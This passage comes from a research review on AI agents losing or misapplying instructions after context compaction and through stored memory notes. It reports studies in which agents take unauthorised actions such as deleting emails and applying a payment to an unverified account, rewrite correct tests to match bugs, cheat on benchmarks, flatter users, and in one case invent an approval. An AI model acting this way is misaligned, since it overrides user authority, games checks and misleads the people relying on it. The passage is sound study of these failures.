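Tirmazi and colleagues leave the mathematics of repeated compaction as an open problem, but they point out that later summaries can only discard more, so a series of compactions can't preserve anything that a single one can't. OpenAI's Codex program displays a warning that several compactions can make the model less accurate.

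### From a missing rule to a broken one

An agent that has lost a rule may never have occasion to break it. Three of the studies compared what agents did when a summary contained the rule and when it didn't:

| Setting | Broken when the summary kept the rule | Broken when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench, per rule and compaction | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Salle and colleagues, real coding sessions | 19% | 29% |
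| Wang and colleagues, simulated inbox | 8% | 37% |
| Ying and colleagues, four simulated workplaces | 0% | 87% |

Wang and colleagues modelled the inbox experiment on Yue's case. They gave gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest what to delete, but not to act until told. The software compacted the context at 100,000 tokens and then sent a message, such as "Keep going", that did not authorise any deletion.

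No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted something in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the rule. In one of the 28, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten. The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different messages, so the percentages are less precise than they look. In 47 of the 75 sessions without the rule, the agent deleted nothing, perhaps because it still treated the task as making suggestions.

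Ying and colleagues at Tencent studied what makes a missing rule dangerous. They placed five models in simulated jobs, such as sorting a mailbox or coordinating a calendar, and varied the urgency of the task, whether the summary included the limits on the agent's authority, and whether the software offered an unauthorised action. When the action was available, agents took it in 9% of runs if the summary included the limits and in 55% if it did not. Urgency had a much smaller effect.

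They next tested ten new workplaces, each with an urgent situation and an unauthorised action available. Agents took that action in 62% of runs without the limits and in none of 250 runs with them. The 87% in the table comes from four of these workplaces that had produced especially high rates. In the same four, Ying and colleagues also tested a summary that kept the limits, and agents took the unauthorised action in none of 100 runs.

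The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so these figures don't show how often ordinary summaries lose such limits. It is also debatable whether the 87% figure measures disobedience. The agent's behaviour conflicted with its full history but was consistent with the context it could still read, which included a goal and a tool that achieved it, but nothing that reserved the decision for someone else.

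The ProgramBench rates are low partly because the agent had little reason to cheat during most stretches of work. The analysis found only 26 violations across 4,980 combinations of a compaction and a rule, so the difference between 0.3% and 0.6% could easily be due to chance. The difference in the real coding sessions could be too. Compaction can't explain most of the cheating by Claude Opus 4.6, because the model broke a rule before the first compaction in 10 of its 12 offending runs.

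Wang and colleagues also checked how much a surviving rule affects behaviour. After each compaction they gave gpt-oss-120b a request and two possible responses, only one of which obeyed the rule. With no rule anywhere in the history, it chose the obedient response 46% to 51% of the time. With the rule placed directly after the summary, it did so in at least 93% of cases. They measure a summary's effect by where it falls between these two:

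effective retention = (with summary − without rule) / (with rule after summary − without rule)

When gpt-oss-120b summarised the tool-use histories itself, using the Pi prompt, its summaries preserved a little over a quarter of the effect the rule could have had. The fraction is (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1) ≈ 0.28.

Even when the model could read the full 100,000-token history, including the rule in the first message, it chose the response that followed the rule in only 59% to 71% of cases. A rule can therefore lose much of its effect just because it is far back in the history, so never compacting would solve only part of the problem.

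### Keeping the rule

The simplest remedy is to put lasting rules where compaction doesn't affect them. In OpenCode, the agent's standing instructions go into every new context unchanged, while the summary replaces the first user message. If the ProgramBench rules had been among the standing instructions, no summary could have dropped them. But users often think of a rule halfway through a conversation, and they may not know which of their words the software will keep.

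Wang and colleagues automated this with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which reads each user message as it arrives and copies any lasting rule into a separate list. The software adds this list after every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules, and the share of responses that followed the rules rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Telling the summarising model to preserve every rule was much less effective. In the chat histories, it raised the share of rules that survived from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another open-weight model.

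The separate list did worst on rules about actions, such as Yue's, catching 88% of them. Wang and colleagues describe how it adds rules and skips duplicates, but not how it removes rules. "Don't act until I tell you to" would still be on the list after Yue had approved the deletions, and a later summary might not mention her approval. The list can also include a rule that the user meant only for the current task, so the agent can apply it too widely.

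Users can restate their rules after compaction. In the inbox experiment, doing so in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The newer models that Ying and colleagues tested broke limits that were in their context in 9% of runs in the first experiment and in none in the later ones, so they might also follow a restated rule more reliably. Restating a rule also depends on the user noticing that compaction has happened.

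Saving the full history to a file preserves every instruction, but Salle and colleagues found that it didn't improve task scores. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench dropped from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't report whether saving the history helped agents keep the rules. An agent that has forgotten a rule has little reason to search the file for it, and may not know that anything is missing.

*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, November 2026) tests whether telling an agent that its history has been compacted helps. It uses a real session in which a coding agent, running on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, had found a way to fix a problem with copying text from a terminal. Before the agent had built the fix, its history was compacted for the first time. It then built something else and told the user that the original approach was impossible.

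Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before that compaction. The agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs without compaction and in 13 of 35 runs with the ordinary Pi summary. It kept to its plan in 24 of 35 runs with their own tool, which preserves the agent's visible messages word for word, flags what is missing and lets the agent search the old history.

They then removed the text that told the agent about its compacted history. The number fell to 20 of 35. This difference could be due to chance, but with so few runs the test could only have detected a large effect. The text seemed to change what agents looked for. When they had it, 8 of 37 searches of the old history concerned earlier designs or decisions, compared with none of 37 when they didn't. Most of the searches without the text were for the exact output of a command.

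Keeping the agent's own words probably matters more. Even when the search could no longer return the agent's earlier reasoning, where it had stated its decision, the agent kept to its plan in 40 of 70 runs. Of the 35 ordinary summaries, 26 flatly stated that the fix couldn't be done, which was false, and some agents then repeated this as something they had confirmed themselves. Claudius likewise treated a false record as experience after its invented meeting. The study covers a single case, though, and Woolford designed the tool that performed best. It also concerns a plan rather than a rule, so it doesn't show that the same text would have preserved Yue's instruction.

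All these remedies still rely on the model to read the rule and obey it. Software can instead enforce approval by holding every call to the delete tool until the user clicks a button. The model can still propose any action, but p(*a* | *c*) no longer determines what happens to the inbox. The studies didn't test this, and Wang and colleagues deliberately let deletions go through without such a check. The check works only if it covers every way of deleting mail, and an agent that can run arbitrary commands might do so without the delete tool. Users who have to approve hundreds of deletions one by one may also stop reading them, so it would be better to show the whole list once.

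Many rules are too vague for software to enforce and have to stay in the context as text. A program can't easily tell, for example, whether an implementation is original. But all 26 violations that Salle and colleagues counted after compactions in ProgramBench were of the ban on internet access, which they could have enforced by disconnecting the agent's machine. Similarly, a stop button that ends the loop directly would enforce Yue's stop messages even if the model hadn't read them or the last summary had left them out.

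## Notes applied where they do not belong

An agent can remember an instruction correctly and still apply it too broadly. In one test, a user asked an agent to delete some benchmark results. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied, "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The agent deleted the files and saved a note that this user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a new session, the user asked it to apply the settings for a month-end payment run of about $1.2 million. The settings sent the money to an unverified outside account, and the agent applied them without comment.

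In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues at Princeton and Anthropic (2026) simulated the payment task ten times with the note and ten times without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied the settings every time with the note and never without it. Unlike Summer Yue's agent, which lost its instruction in a summary, this agent still had its instruction but followed it in a situation it wasn't meant for.

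### The scope of a note

Liang and colleagues compare three sets of situations:

- sc(*H*): those in which the history justifies a preference or procedure
- sc(*m*): those that the wording of the memory covers
- sc_π(*m*): those in which the agent, π, acts on the memory

The note "Ruth: no flights before 10" is too broad. Ruth said that she drives her son to school, so sc(*H*) contains only departures from home on school mornings. But sc(*m*) contains every flight before 10, including one in August and the flight back from Lisbon. If the agent rejects a good eight o'clock flight home because of the note, the mistake occurred when the note was written, because that is when sc(*m*) became larger than sc(*H*).

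A better note would be "no flights before 10 on school days". If the agent still rejected the early flight in August, it would be overgeneralising when it read the note, because the wording doesn't cover that flight.

The paper has a minimal example of the difference. Suppose that acting without asking is right in one context, c₀, and harmful in all others. The agent can store either of two notes:

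- m_full = (act, c₀)
- m_gist = (act, ·)

An agent that follows its notes exactly does no harm with m_full, because it acts without asking only in c₀. With m_gist it acts without asking everywhere, so its rate of harmful actions rises from zero to P(x ≠ c₀), the share of situations that differ from the original one. The remembered action is still correct in c₀. An agent that overgeneralises when it reads its notes would do harm even with m_full.

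All three of the paper's experiments compare agents that have no memory with agents that have a note the same model wrote about an earlier session. The first and third, on skipping confirmation and on repairing tests, also include agents that have a raw transcript of that session instead. A transcript has the same scope as the history it records, so any harm it causes must come from how the agent reads it. The software put the memory into the context automatically, so retrieval played no part.

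### Permission to skip confirmation

In the first experiment, the agents did 20 minor chores, such as deleting a to-do file or revoking an unused token. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to ask, in one of six ways. This gave 120 sessions per model.

The agents then faced 300 simulated tasks, half in coding and half in everyday life. A model judge rated the median stakes of these tasks at 9 out of 10, compared with 2 for the chores. In 200 of the tasks, looking at the details revealed a reason to ask the user before acting. In the other 100, no user was available, but the agent could run an optional check to reveal the problem. The agents also had instructions to be careful with irreversible actions.

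Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in under 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the type of task, and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. These are the averages for all five Claude models on the 200 tasks where they could have asked:

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
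| Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

The chores were all coding tasks, but the notes did about as much harm in everyday tasks. The notes also affected behavior the user had not complained about. In one task, a user asked the agent to cancel a supposedly duplicate appointment. The agent could have compared the two records without bothering anyone, and would have found that they belonged to different people. Sonnet 4.6 always compared them when it had no memory and never did when it had a note.

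A remark about speed had a similar effect. When users opened a chore with "you should prioritize speed here", only 32 of the models' 575 notes tied the priority to that chore. The notes raised the rate of unsafe actions to 51–72% for Sonnet 4.6 and 13–28% for Opus 4.7.

These rates don't measure how often agents do harm in ordinary use. Liang and colleagues wrote the tasks to provoke this failure, and each agent had one short memory instead of years of mixed notes.

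### Comfort and criticism

In the second experiment, some users told an agent about a painful event, such as failing an exam, asked for kindness, and mentioned a hobby they couldn't bear to hear criticised. Others described a setback that they blamed on lenient feedback and complained about people who reassured them. The agents wrote notes about these conversations and later judged unrelated work that the users said was their own.

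Opus 4.7 was given a calculation of the chance of drawing two face cards from a pack. The method was right, but the final answer was 12/221 instead of 11/221. Without memory, the model missed the error in two of ten replies. It was also tested with ten different notes about kindness, one at a time, and missed the error with nine of them. In one reply it wrongly confirmed that 66/1326 reduces to 12/221.

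The effect was smaller on 992 incorrect solutions. With notes, Opus 4.7 missed 21.8% of the errors, up from 15.6%, and Sonnet 4.6 missed 29.3%, up from 22.0%. On flawed olympiad proofs, notes about kindness significantly raised the grades given by only two of the five Claude models, and by less than 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The largest changes were in poetry. When choosing between two poems, Sonnet 4.6 picked the user's weaker poem 55% of the time with memory, compared with 21% without it. Judging poems is more subjective, so a note can influence the choice more easily, and it is harder to call the result an error.

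Notes about rigour had the opposite effect, making the models more critical. Opus 4.7 reported flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. When the user's poem was the stronger one, it preferred that poem 24% of the time, down from 55%. All five models also gave strong proofs lower grades. There were only 40 sound arguments, but the rise in reported flaws is far too large to be due to chance.

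An agent can also misapply a note that is in scope. One user had asked for blunt criticism of "a whole stack of arguments", so they wanted a strict review, but not invented flaws. The agent could have kept the strict tone and still reported that an argument was sound, just as it could have been kind about the card problem while correcting the answer.

### Repaired tests

In the third experiment, someone had deliberately changed how the code behaved but forgotten to update the test that checked it. The code was correct and read-only, so the right repair was to change the test. Agents did this in ten sessions and kept notes, such as an instruction to treat the code as the "source of truth".

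They then met 50 safeguards with the opposite problem, a correct test and broken code. For example, a permission check gave unknown users the rights of an administrator. The agents couldn't edit the code, so they should have left the test failing and reported the bug. Liang and colleagues counted how often the agent instead changed the test so that it no longer caught the defect:

| Model | No memory | Transcripts | Note |
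|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

In 79% of the altered tests, the agent rewrote the expected result to match the bug. Correcting the code later would make such a test fail. Opus 4.7 changed the permission test "per our usual pattern" and said in the same reply that the code looked like a security bug.

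An agent that has seen ten outdated tests in ten sessions has good reason to expect an eleventh. But according to the code's documentation, unknown users should have no rights, and this was much better evidence about this case than the note was.

The agents also worked on 348 tasks from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The instructions told the agents not to modify the tests. Notes from the ten repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's went from 18% to 19%. In one run, Sonnet 5 dismissed the ban on changing tests as boilerplate and deleted an assertion, citing ten earlier cases in its notes.

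Fable 5 may be less resistant than this suggests. Runs that reached 300 messages counted as honest, and the notes changed how many runs got that far. Among runs that finished, the notes raised Fable 5's cheating rate from 22% to 34% and Opus 4.8's from 60% to 95%. Finished runs aren't a fair sample either, because cheating is a quick way to finish. In the safeguard experiment, a safety filter also stopped 39% of Fable 5's sessions with notes, and those counted as leaving the test alone. Excluding the stopped sessions, Fable 5 interfered with the test in 8.7% of sessions with notes.

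The results for individual models depend on very few notes. Opus 4.8 altered 7% of tests after one repair session, 8% after five, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. Each figure comes from six notes, so one or two bad notes can change it substantially.

An agent can draw too broad a lesson on its own. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives an example from ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, where an agent recorded that changing a substance's state may require a lighter, fire or an oven. This lesson is useful for boiling water but misleading when the task is to freeze it.

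### Why reading the notes is not enough

If agents go wrong because their notes are too broad, someone could find and correct those notes, and many are easy to spot. Liang and colleagues used a model to rate 599 permission notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. The model rated 93% of the notes as broader than the user's instruction, by two levels on average.

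But notes at the middle level of the scale or below led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, nearly as often as notes at the top level (86%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than the Claude models, but its own notes still made it act less safely in most settings.

The table of unsafe actions suggests a reason. For every Claude model, between 69% and 94% of permission notes stated a standing rule, yet the unsafe rate was 80% for Sonnet 4.6 and 5% for Fable 5. The harm depends on sc_π(*m*), which both the agent and the note's text determine, but a person reading the note sees only sc(*m*).

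The wording of notes matters to some extent. When the memory file already held a long description of the user's hobbies, Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer standing rules, and its average unsafe rate fell from 80% to 53%. The standing rules it still wrote were as harmful as before. A reviewer can therefore find some dangerous notes by reading them, but can't establish that a narrow note is safe that way.

Keeping the transcript instead of notes doesn't always prevent unsafe actions. On the 153 tasks with a single item, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions with notes as with transcripts. On the other 47, the agent had to apply a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions, one of which was harmful, and Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in about 83% of runs with either form of memory. The researchers don't know why. Perhaps a batch marked as reviewed resembles a chore the user has already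 approved, whereas in a single-item task, the transcript's details of the old chore make it clear that the new task is different.

### An agent's own mistakes

A model can also continue a pattern in its record that no one has written down as a rule. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this for patterns of mistakes. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% chance of getting each step right would take ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) ≈ 69 turns to make a mistake in half of its runs.

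The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and length can't explain the fall because the history was equally long each time. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate when a long history was correct, but still got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models were producing the most likely continuation, as they were trained to do, and that a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

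Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to those answers.

Some newer models still have this problem. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After five turns that each attributed a wrong solution to the model, accuracy on coding problems fell by an average of 36%. Earlier wrong answers cut accuracy on questions about shapes by 37%. Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason for only 2,048 tokens before answering, and a longer limit might have protected it. The models also changed sides on controversial questions in 28% of replies when the history showed them taking the opposite view, compared with 18% when the user took that view.

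In both studies the researchers planted the errors, and nobody in the conversation pointed them out. Agents often do get feedback, for example when a program crashes. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error went on to recover from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. The difference may arise partly because the agents had first recovered from types of error that were easier for them to fix. Small models seem to benefit less from feedback. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters did 6.1 points worse when it reflected on its failed program than when it started over without seeing it.

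One way to remove older mistakes from an agent's record is to show it only its most recent turns. Sinha and colleagues found that this helped, but their task requires only the latest total. Most agents' mistakes also leave traces in files, databases or other people's inboxes, and those remain when the record is cut.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested how editing an agent's history affects later work. They had GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 5 take over 319 unfinished tasks in which an agent had entered a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. The models filled in 50% of the next few entries correctly with the unedited history, 44% when the history falsely showed the agent entering the right value, and 66% when the history kept the mistake but included an added user message that pointed it out and gave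 the right value.

The false history may have made the entry look finished, so that the new agent didn't return to it. But most of the loss came from other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues can't explain why. The helpful message also came from the user, while the false entry appeared as the agent's own action, so some of the difference may come from who seemed to be speaking. When an agent's record contains a mistake, adding a correction still seems better than rewriting the record.

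### Preferences that users want remembered

Users can reasonably object to this caution. Someone who says "stop asking me" after deleting one scratch file doesn't want the same question about the next one. A note that covered only those benchmark results would be useless. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) studied 20 people who used ChatGPT for software work. They generally liked personalisation when it saved them effort, and they preferred memory limited to a project over memory about themselves.

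So the agent has to generalise, and it is hard to decide how far. Liang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing tasks that were clearly outside the original scope. Real requests are often less clear, such as a request to delete a scratch file that a colleague may still need.

One way to decide is to compare costs. An agent should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that something is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is what the interruption costs the user. Suppose *p* is 1 in 1,000 and the user would pay a dollar to avoid a question. For a scratch file worth $50, the expected loss is five cents, so the agent should go ahead. For a payment run of $1.2 million it is $1,200, so the agent should ask. The numbers are made up, but even a user who hates questions twenty times as much should get one about the payment.

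The agent learned something about *c* from the user's complaint, but the note it wrote, "don't ask", is right only when *L* is small. A note such as "finds questions about minor clean-ups annoying" would have applied correctly in later situations too. The complaint is also no reason to skip a check the agent can run by itself, since that takes only a little of the user's time.

Some benchmarks now treat the scope of a remembered preference as a matter of judgement. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) has the model choose whether to ignore a preference, let it support the answer or let it dominate. The grading instructions in *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describe a remembered preference as potentially useful but "not automatically the controlling rule". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tries to learn how a memory should be used from users' comparisons of replies that use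 the same memory in different ways.

Some notes also apply only for a limited time. One person interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, would rather the companion not remember a passing mood at all, but thought a week was long enough if it had to. Another complained that an AI treated them as introverted in every situation, though they were sometimes outgoing.

A preference can do harm even when the user wants it applied everywhere. According to *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a stored request such as "keep it brief" can make assistants leave critical information out of later answers, usually without any sign of the omission. The paper proposes that an assistant tell the user when it shortens an answer. The user still gets a short answer and can ask for the rest.

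### Trying out a note before storing it

*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a note's effect before an agent keeps it. In the paper's example, a user asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague, and the agent records that the user is vegetarian. Weeks later, the agent refuses to suggest a steakhouse for the user's birthday.

Their method, ConMem, has a model invent three future requests. The note should help with one of them and make no difference to another. The third contains a change, such as a different person or a new situation, that could tempt the agent to misuse the note. The model answers each request with and without the note. One judge, who doesn't know which answer used the note, picks the better answer, and another decides whether the note caused the difference. Each request then gets a score:

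| Request | Helpful use of the note | Unnecessary use | Risky use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note should help | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Note should not matter | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Note could mislead | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

ConMem stores the note if the average is positive and discards it if the average is negative. If the average is zero, another judge decides.

The note "Ruth: no flights before 10" helps with a flight on a school morning (+1) and makes no difference to a question about currency (0). If the third request is for a flight in August and the agent wrongly rejects an early one (−1.5), the average is about −0.17, so ConMem discards the note and Ruth has to explain her mornings again. If the model doesn't generate an August request and the third request causes no trouble, the average is +0.33 and the note stays as broad as it was. Neither result is right, because the note should again be limited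 to school mornings, and ConMem can only keep or discard it.

Zhang and colleagues tested ConMem on 1,079 possible memories that real users had marked as worth storing or not. A model wrote the conversations behind the memories. ConMem's decisions matched the users' in 75.2% of cases. This is a modest result, since storing every memory would have matched them in 72.2%. ConMem rejected 39% of the memories that users didn't want. MemoryBank, an older method, rejected 70% of them but also rejected more of the memories that users wanted.

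ConMem did worst on the problem in *The Memory Trap*, catching 4 of the 31 memories that users had rejected because the agent would apply them in the wrong context. The invented requests often failed to expose the risk, and a model that misses a boundary when it writes a note may also fail to test it. With GPT-5.6 in place of Qwen3.8-Max, ConMem rejected 55% of all unwanted memories, so better models may help. Each decision takes about 14 model calls, which is a lot for a remark about restaurants but may be worthwhile for a note that grants permission.

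Liang and colleagues suggest other remedies but did not test them. Agents could learn to record the task, the occasion and the person who gave permission. This would improve the notes, but the results with transcripts suggest that some agents would still apply them too widely. Models could also learn to treat a remembered preference as evidence rather than an order when the stakes are high.

The third remedy is for the software to ask the user before treating a remembered preference as permission for an irreversible action. This depends less on the model's judgement, but someone has to decide which actions require confirmation. Deleting the benchmark results was irreversible too, so a rule based on irreversibility alone would bring back the question the user had complained about. The rule would also have to account for how much the user could lose.

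## Checking what an agent writes into its memory

ConMem tests whether a note would be useful, but a note can also be false. Suppose the agent's memory contains a conversation in which Caroline says she moved from Sweden four years ago, and the agent is about to add "Caroline moved from Germany 4 years ago." If it does, retrieval may later return either country, and the agent may draw further conclusions from the wrong one. Claudius's invented meeting with security entered its notes without any check.

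A gate is a program that checks each new memory entry and decides whether to store it. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) uses Caroline's move as an example of what a gate should catch.

### How the gate decides

Suppose Caroline's latest message mentions leaving Germany four years ago. The gate handles it like this:

1. The model extracts a claim from the message: "Caroline moved from Germany 4 years ago."
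2. The software searches the memory store for related entries and finds the one about Sweden.
3. It shows the model the claim and the related entries, and asks how strongly they support the claim. The scale runs from 0 (unsupported or contradicted) through 0.5 (ambiguous) to 1 (fully supported).
4. It asks the same question five times and averages the scores.
5. It stores the claim if the average is at least 0.7 and discards it otherwise.

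If the five scores are 0, 0, 0.2, 0 and 0, the average is 0.04 and the gate rejects Germany. Asking ten times instead of once improved the results by at most two percentage points, probably because a model that misreads an entry once tends to misread it every time.

A gate can also compare the claim with the text it came from. This catches details the model made up while extracting the claim, but it wouldn't catch the claim about Germany, because the message does mention Germany. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found this weakness in a consistency check called A-MemGuard. Because the false entries came with source texts that supported them, the check rejected at most 1% of them with three of four model families and 18% with the fourth.

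### Fifty planted errors

To test their gate, Zhang and Li took 50 facts from ten long conversations and had a model change one detail in each fact, such as replacing Sweden with Germany. The model then turned both versions into chat messages. The agent first read the whole conversation, and the researchers put the true facts directly into its memory. They then sent it all 100 messages, so a gate that admitted everything would have made half of the new entries false.

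In this table, contamination is the share of admitted entries that are false, and precision is the share that are true. The entry counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | True entries admitted (of 50) | False entries admitted (of 50) | Contamination | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29 | 15 | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Llama4-Scout | 26 | 11 | 29.7% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34 | 8 | 19.0% | 81.0% |
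| Gemma4-31B | 30 | 7 | 18.9% | 81.1% |

On a second benchmark, with 41 facts from shorter conversations, Qwen2.5-32B accepted 38 of the true entries but also 22 of the false ones. Contamination, the share of accepted entries that were false, was therefore 36.7%.

These percentages depend on half of the entries being false, far more than you would expect in ordinary use. If an agent extracted 1,000 claims and 50 were false, a gate with Qwen's rates on the long conversations would block 35 false claims and 399 true ones. The share of stored claims that are false would fall from 5% to 2.7%, but the agent would lose about two-fifths of the true claims.

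The gate rejected a surprising number of true entries, given that the researchers had just put those facts into memory. In some cases, it seems to have compared the claim with the wrong text. It scored "Calvin went to a car show with his dad" 0 because the stored entry was a long sentence about Dave's motivation for engineering. Some of the false admissions are partly due to how claims were labelled. In one, the researchers had changed the date of a dance class, but the agent extracted only that Jon and Gina had attended a class together. Admitting this claim still counted as an error.

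On a third benchmark, built from five invented texts such as a recipe and a library record, Qwen's contamination fell to 1.2% and the gate kept every true fact. The errors in this benchmark were easier to spot, and some could contain the words "which is incorrect". Zhang and Li treat this result as an upper limit.

### True facts in a false combination

Planted errors show what a gate can catch, but not which errors agents make on their own. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *MEMORY IS A DERIVATION*, examined 400 unaltered entries that memory systems had written about benchmark conversations. Their method, DERIVAUDIT, checks whether an entry follows from the history available when the agent wrote it.

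Each entry cited the passages it was based on. Liu and Zhao compared each entry first with those passages alone, then with up to 12 more found by keyword search in the earlier history. The citations were insufficient for 42.5% of the entries in one dataset and 51.0% in the other, but the larger set of passages supported about 60% of these entries. For example, an entry about Caroline's move might cite a message about the move but not the earlier one that names Sweden, so a check limited to the cited message would reject the entry even though it is true.

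Between 17% and 21% of all entries remained unsupported, though the search may have missed evidence for a few of them.

An unsupported entry can consist largely of true facts. Suppose the history establishes that Caroline moved from Sweden and that she works at a hospital. The agent writes, "Caroline left Sweden to work at a hospital." This makes three claims:

- Caroline moved from Sweden.
- She works at a hospital.
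- The job was her reason for moving.

The history supports the first two claims but never gives a reason for the move. She may have moved to be near her sister and found the job a year later.

One of the unaltered entries stated that Tim had been learning the violin for about four months. In the history, the four months referred to playing the piano, and learning the violin was mentioned separately. The cited passages seemed to support the entry, and the mistake was clear only from the broader history. Another entry described Sharon Brown's hope of founding a sports academy as a project already under way.

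Checking each fact separately misses most unsupported connections between facts. In a controlled test, this method caught 16.5% of them with Qwen3-30B and none with two other models. Asking about the entry as a whole caught 59.5% to 93.7%.

Related facts can also make a false entry more convincing. In another controlled test, Qwen accepted 88% of invalid entries when the history contained facts that made them plausible. It accepted only 10% when the researchers replaced those facts with irrelevant text of the same length, so the length of the history didn't explain the high acceptance rate.

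Outright contradictions, such as writing "Germany" when the history has "Sweden", were rare. Liu and Zhao found that the history contradicted only 4 of the 631 claims in 160 unaltered entries. Agents more often add a reason, attach a detail to the wrong thing or treat a plan as already carried out, and the planted errors hardly test for these mistakes.

### Stopping the errors that agents make themselves

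Liu and Zhao could label 391 of the 400 entries, of which 313 were supported and 78 were not. They then tested three checks. One used only the citations, another used the broader history, and the third also listed the claims that the history had to support. These are the shares of unsupported entries that each check admitted:

| Model | Citations only | Broader history | Broader history and list of claims |
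|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 84.6% | 80.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 76.9% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

The broader history clearly helped with true entries whose citations were incomplete. Qwen kept 94% of them instead of 82%, and Gemma kept 96% instead of 58%. But it did not consistently keep unsupported entries out. Gemma and Llama admitted more of them, and Qwen admitted fewer, 76.9% instead of 84.6%, though that difference could be due to chance.

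Without a gate, 20% of the stored entries would be unsupported. With the third check, the share would be about 17% for Qwen, 14% for Gemma and 18% for Llama. This is a small improvement compared with the results on planted errors. (Models also produced the labels, but human reviewers agreed with them in 96% of a sample.)

Making the check more detailed can lead models to reject more valid entries. When the models also had to verify four extra claims with each valid entry, all known to be true, Gemma's admission rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%. Qwen's barely changed.

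Rejecting true entries seriously harms an agent's performance. When a question depended on an entry, removing that entry raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 percentage points. Distorting an entry raised the failure rate on questions about the distorted detail by 84 to 93 points.

### When Caroline moves house

If the memory store contains "Caroline lives in Boston" and Caroline writes that she now lives in Chicago, a check that requires new entries to agree with earlier ones would reject the update, although both statements were true when she made them.

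Liu and Zhao avoid this mistake by labeling a passage a contradiction only if it concerns the same subject, event and time. By this rule, the Sweden and Germany entries contradict each other because both describe the same move four years ago. If the new entry put the move from Germany last year, both could be true, since Caroline may have moved twice.

Software can handle an update by keeping the old entry and marking it as out of date. *MEMOIR* (2026) describes a system that does this when two entries are similar, a detector finds signs of conflict between them, and a model judge confirms that the newer entry replaces the older one in response to at least two of three differently worded prompts. The system has not yet been evaluated on a large scale.

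An update can also make entries on other subjects out of date. If Caroline has moved to Chicago, her dentist in Boston is probably no longer the right one to call. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this sort of inference with 400 scenarios and found that models struggle to recognise when one change should invalidate related memories.

A memory system has to accept valid updates and resist weak evidence, and doing well at one doesn't guarantee the other. Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, tested six systems on both with 56 constructed episodes. Cognee answered 75% of questions correctly when it should have accepted an update and 88% when it should have kept the old information. A-MEM scored 91% and 86%, and Mem0 scored 29% and 55%.

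The systems often lost track of who had said what. On questions about sources, they scored between 18% and 65%, while a model that read the complete episodes scored 66%. Without the source, a later reader can't tell whether Caroline announced her move to Chicago or a colleague guessed that she would move there.

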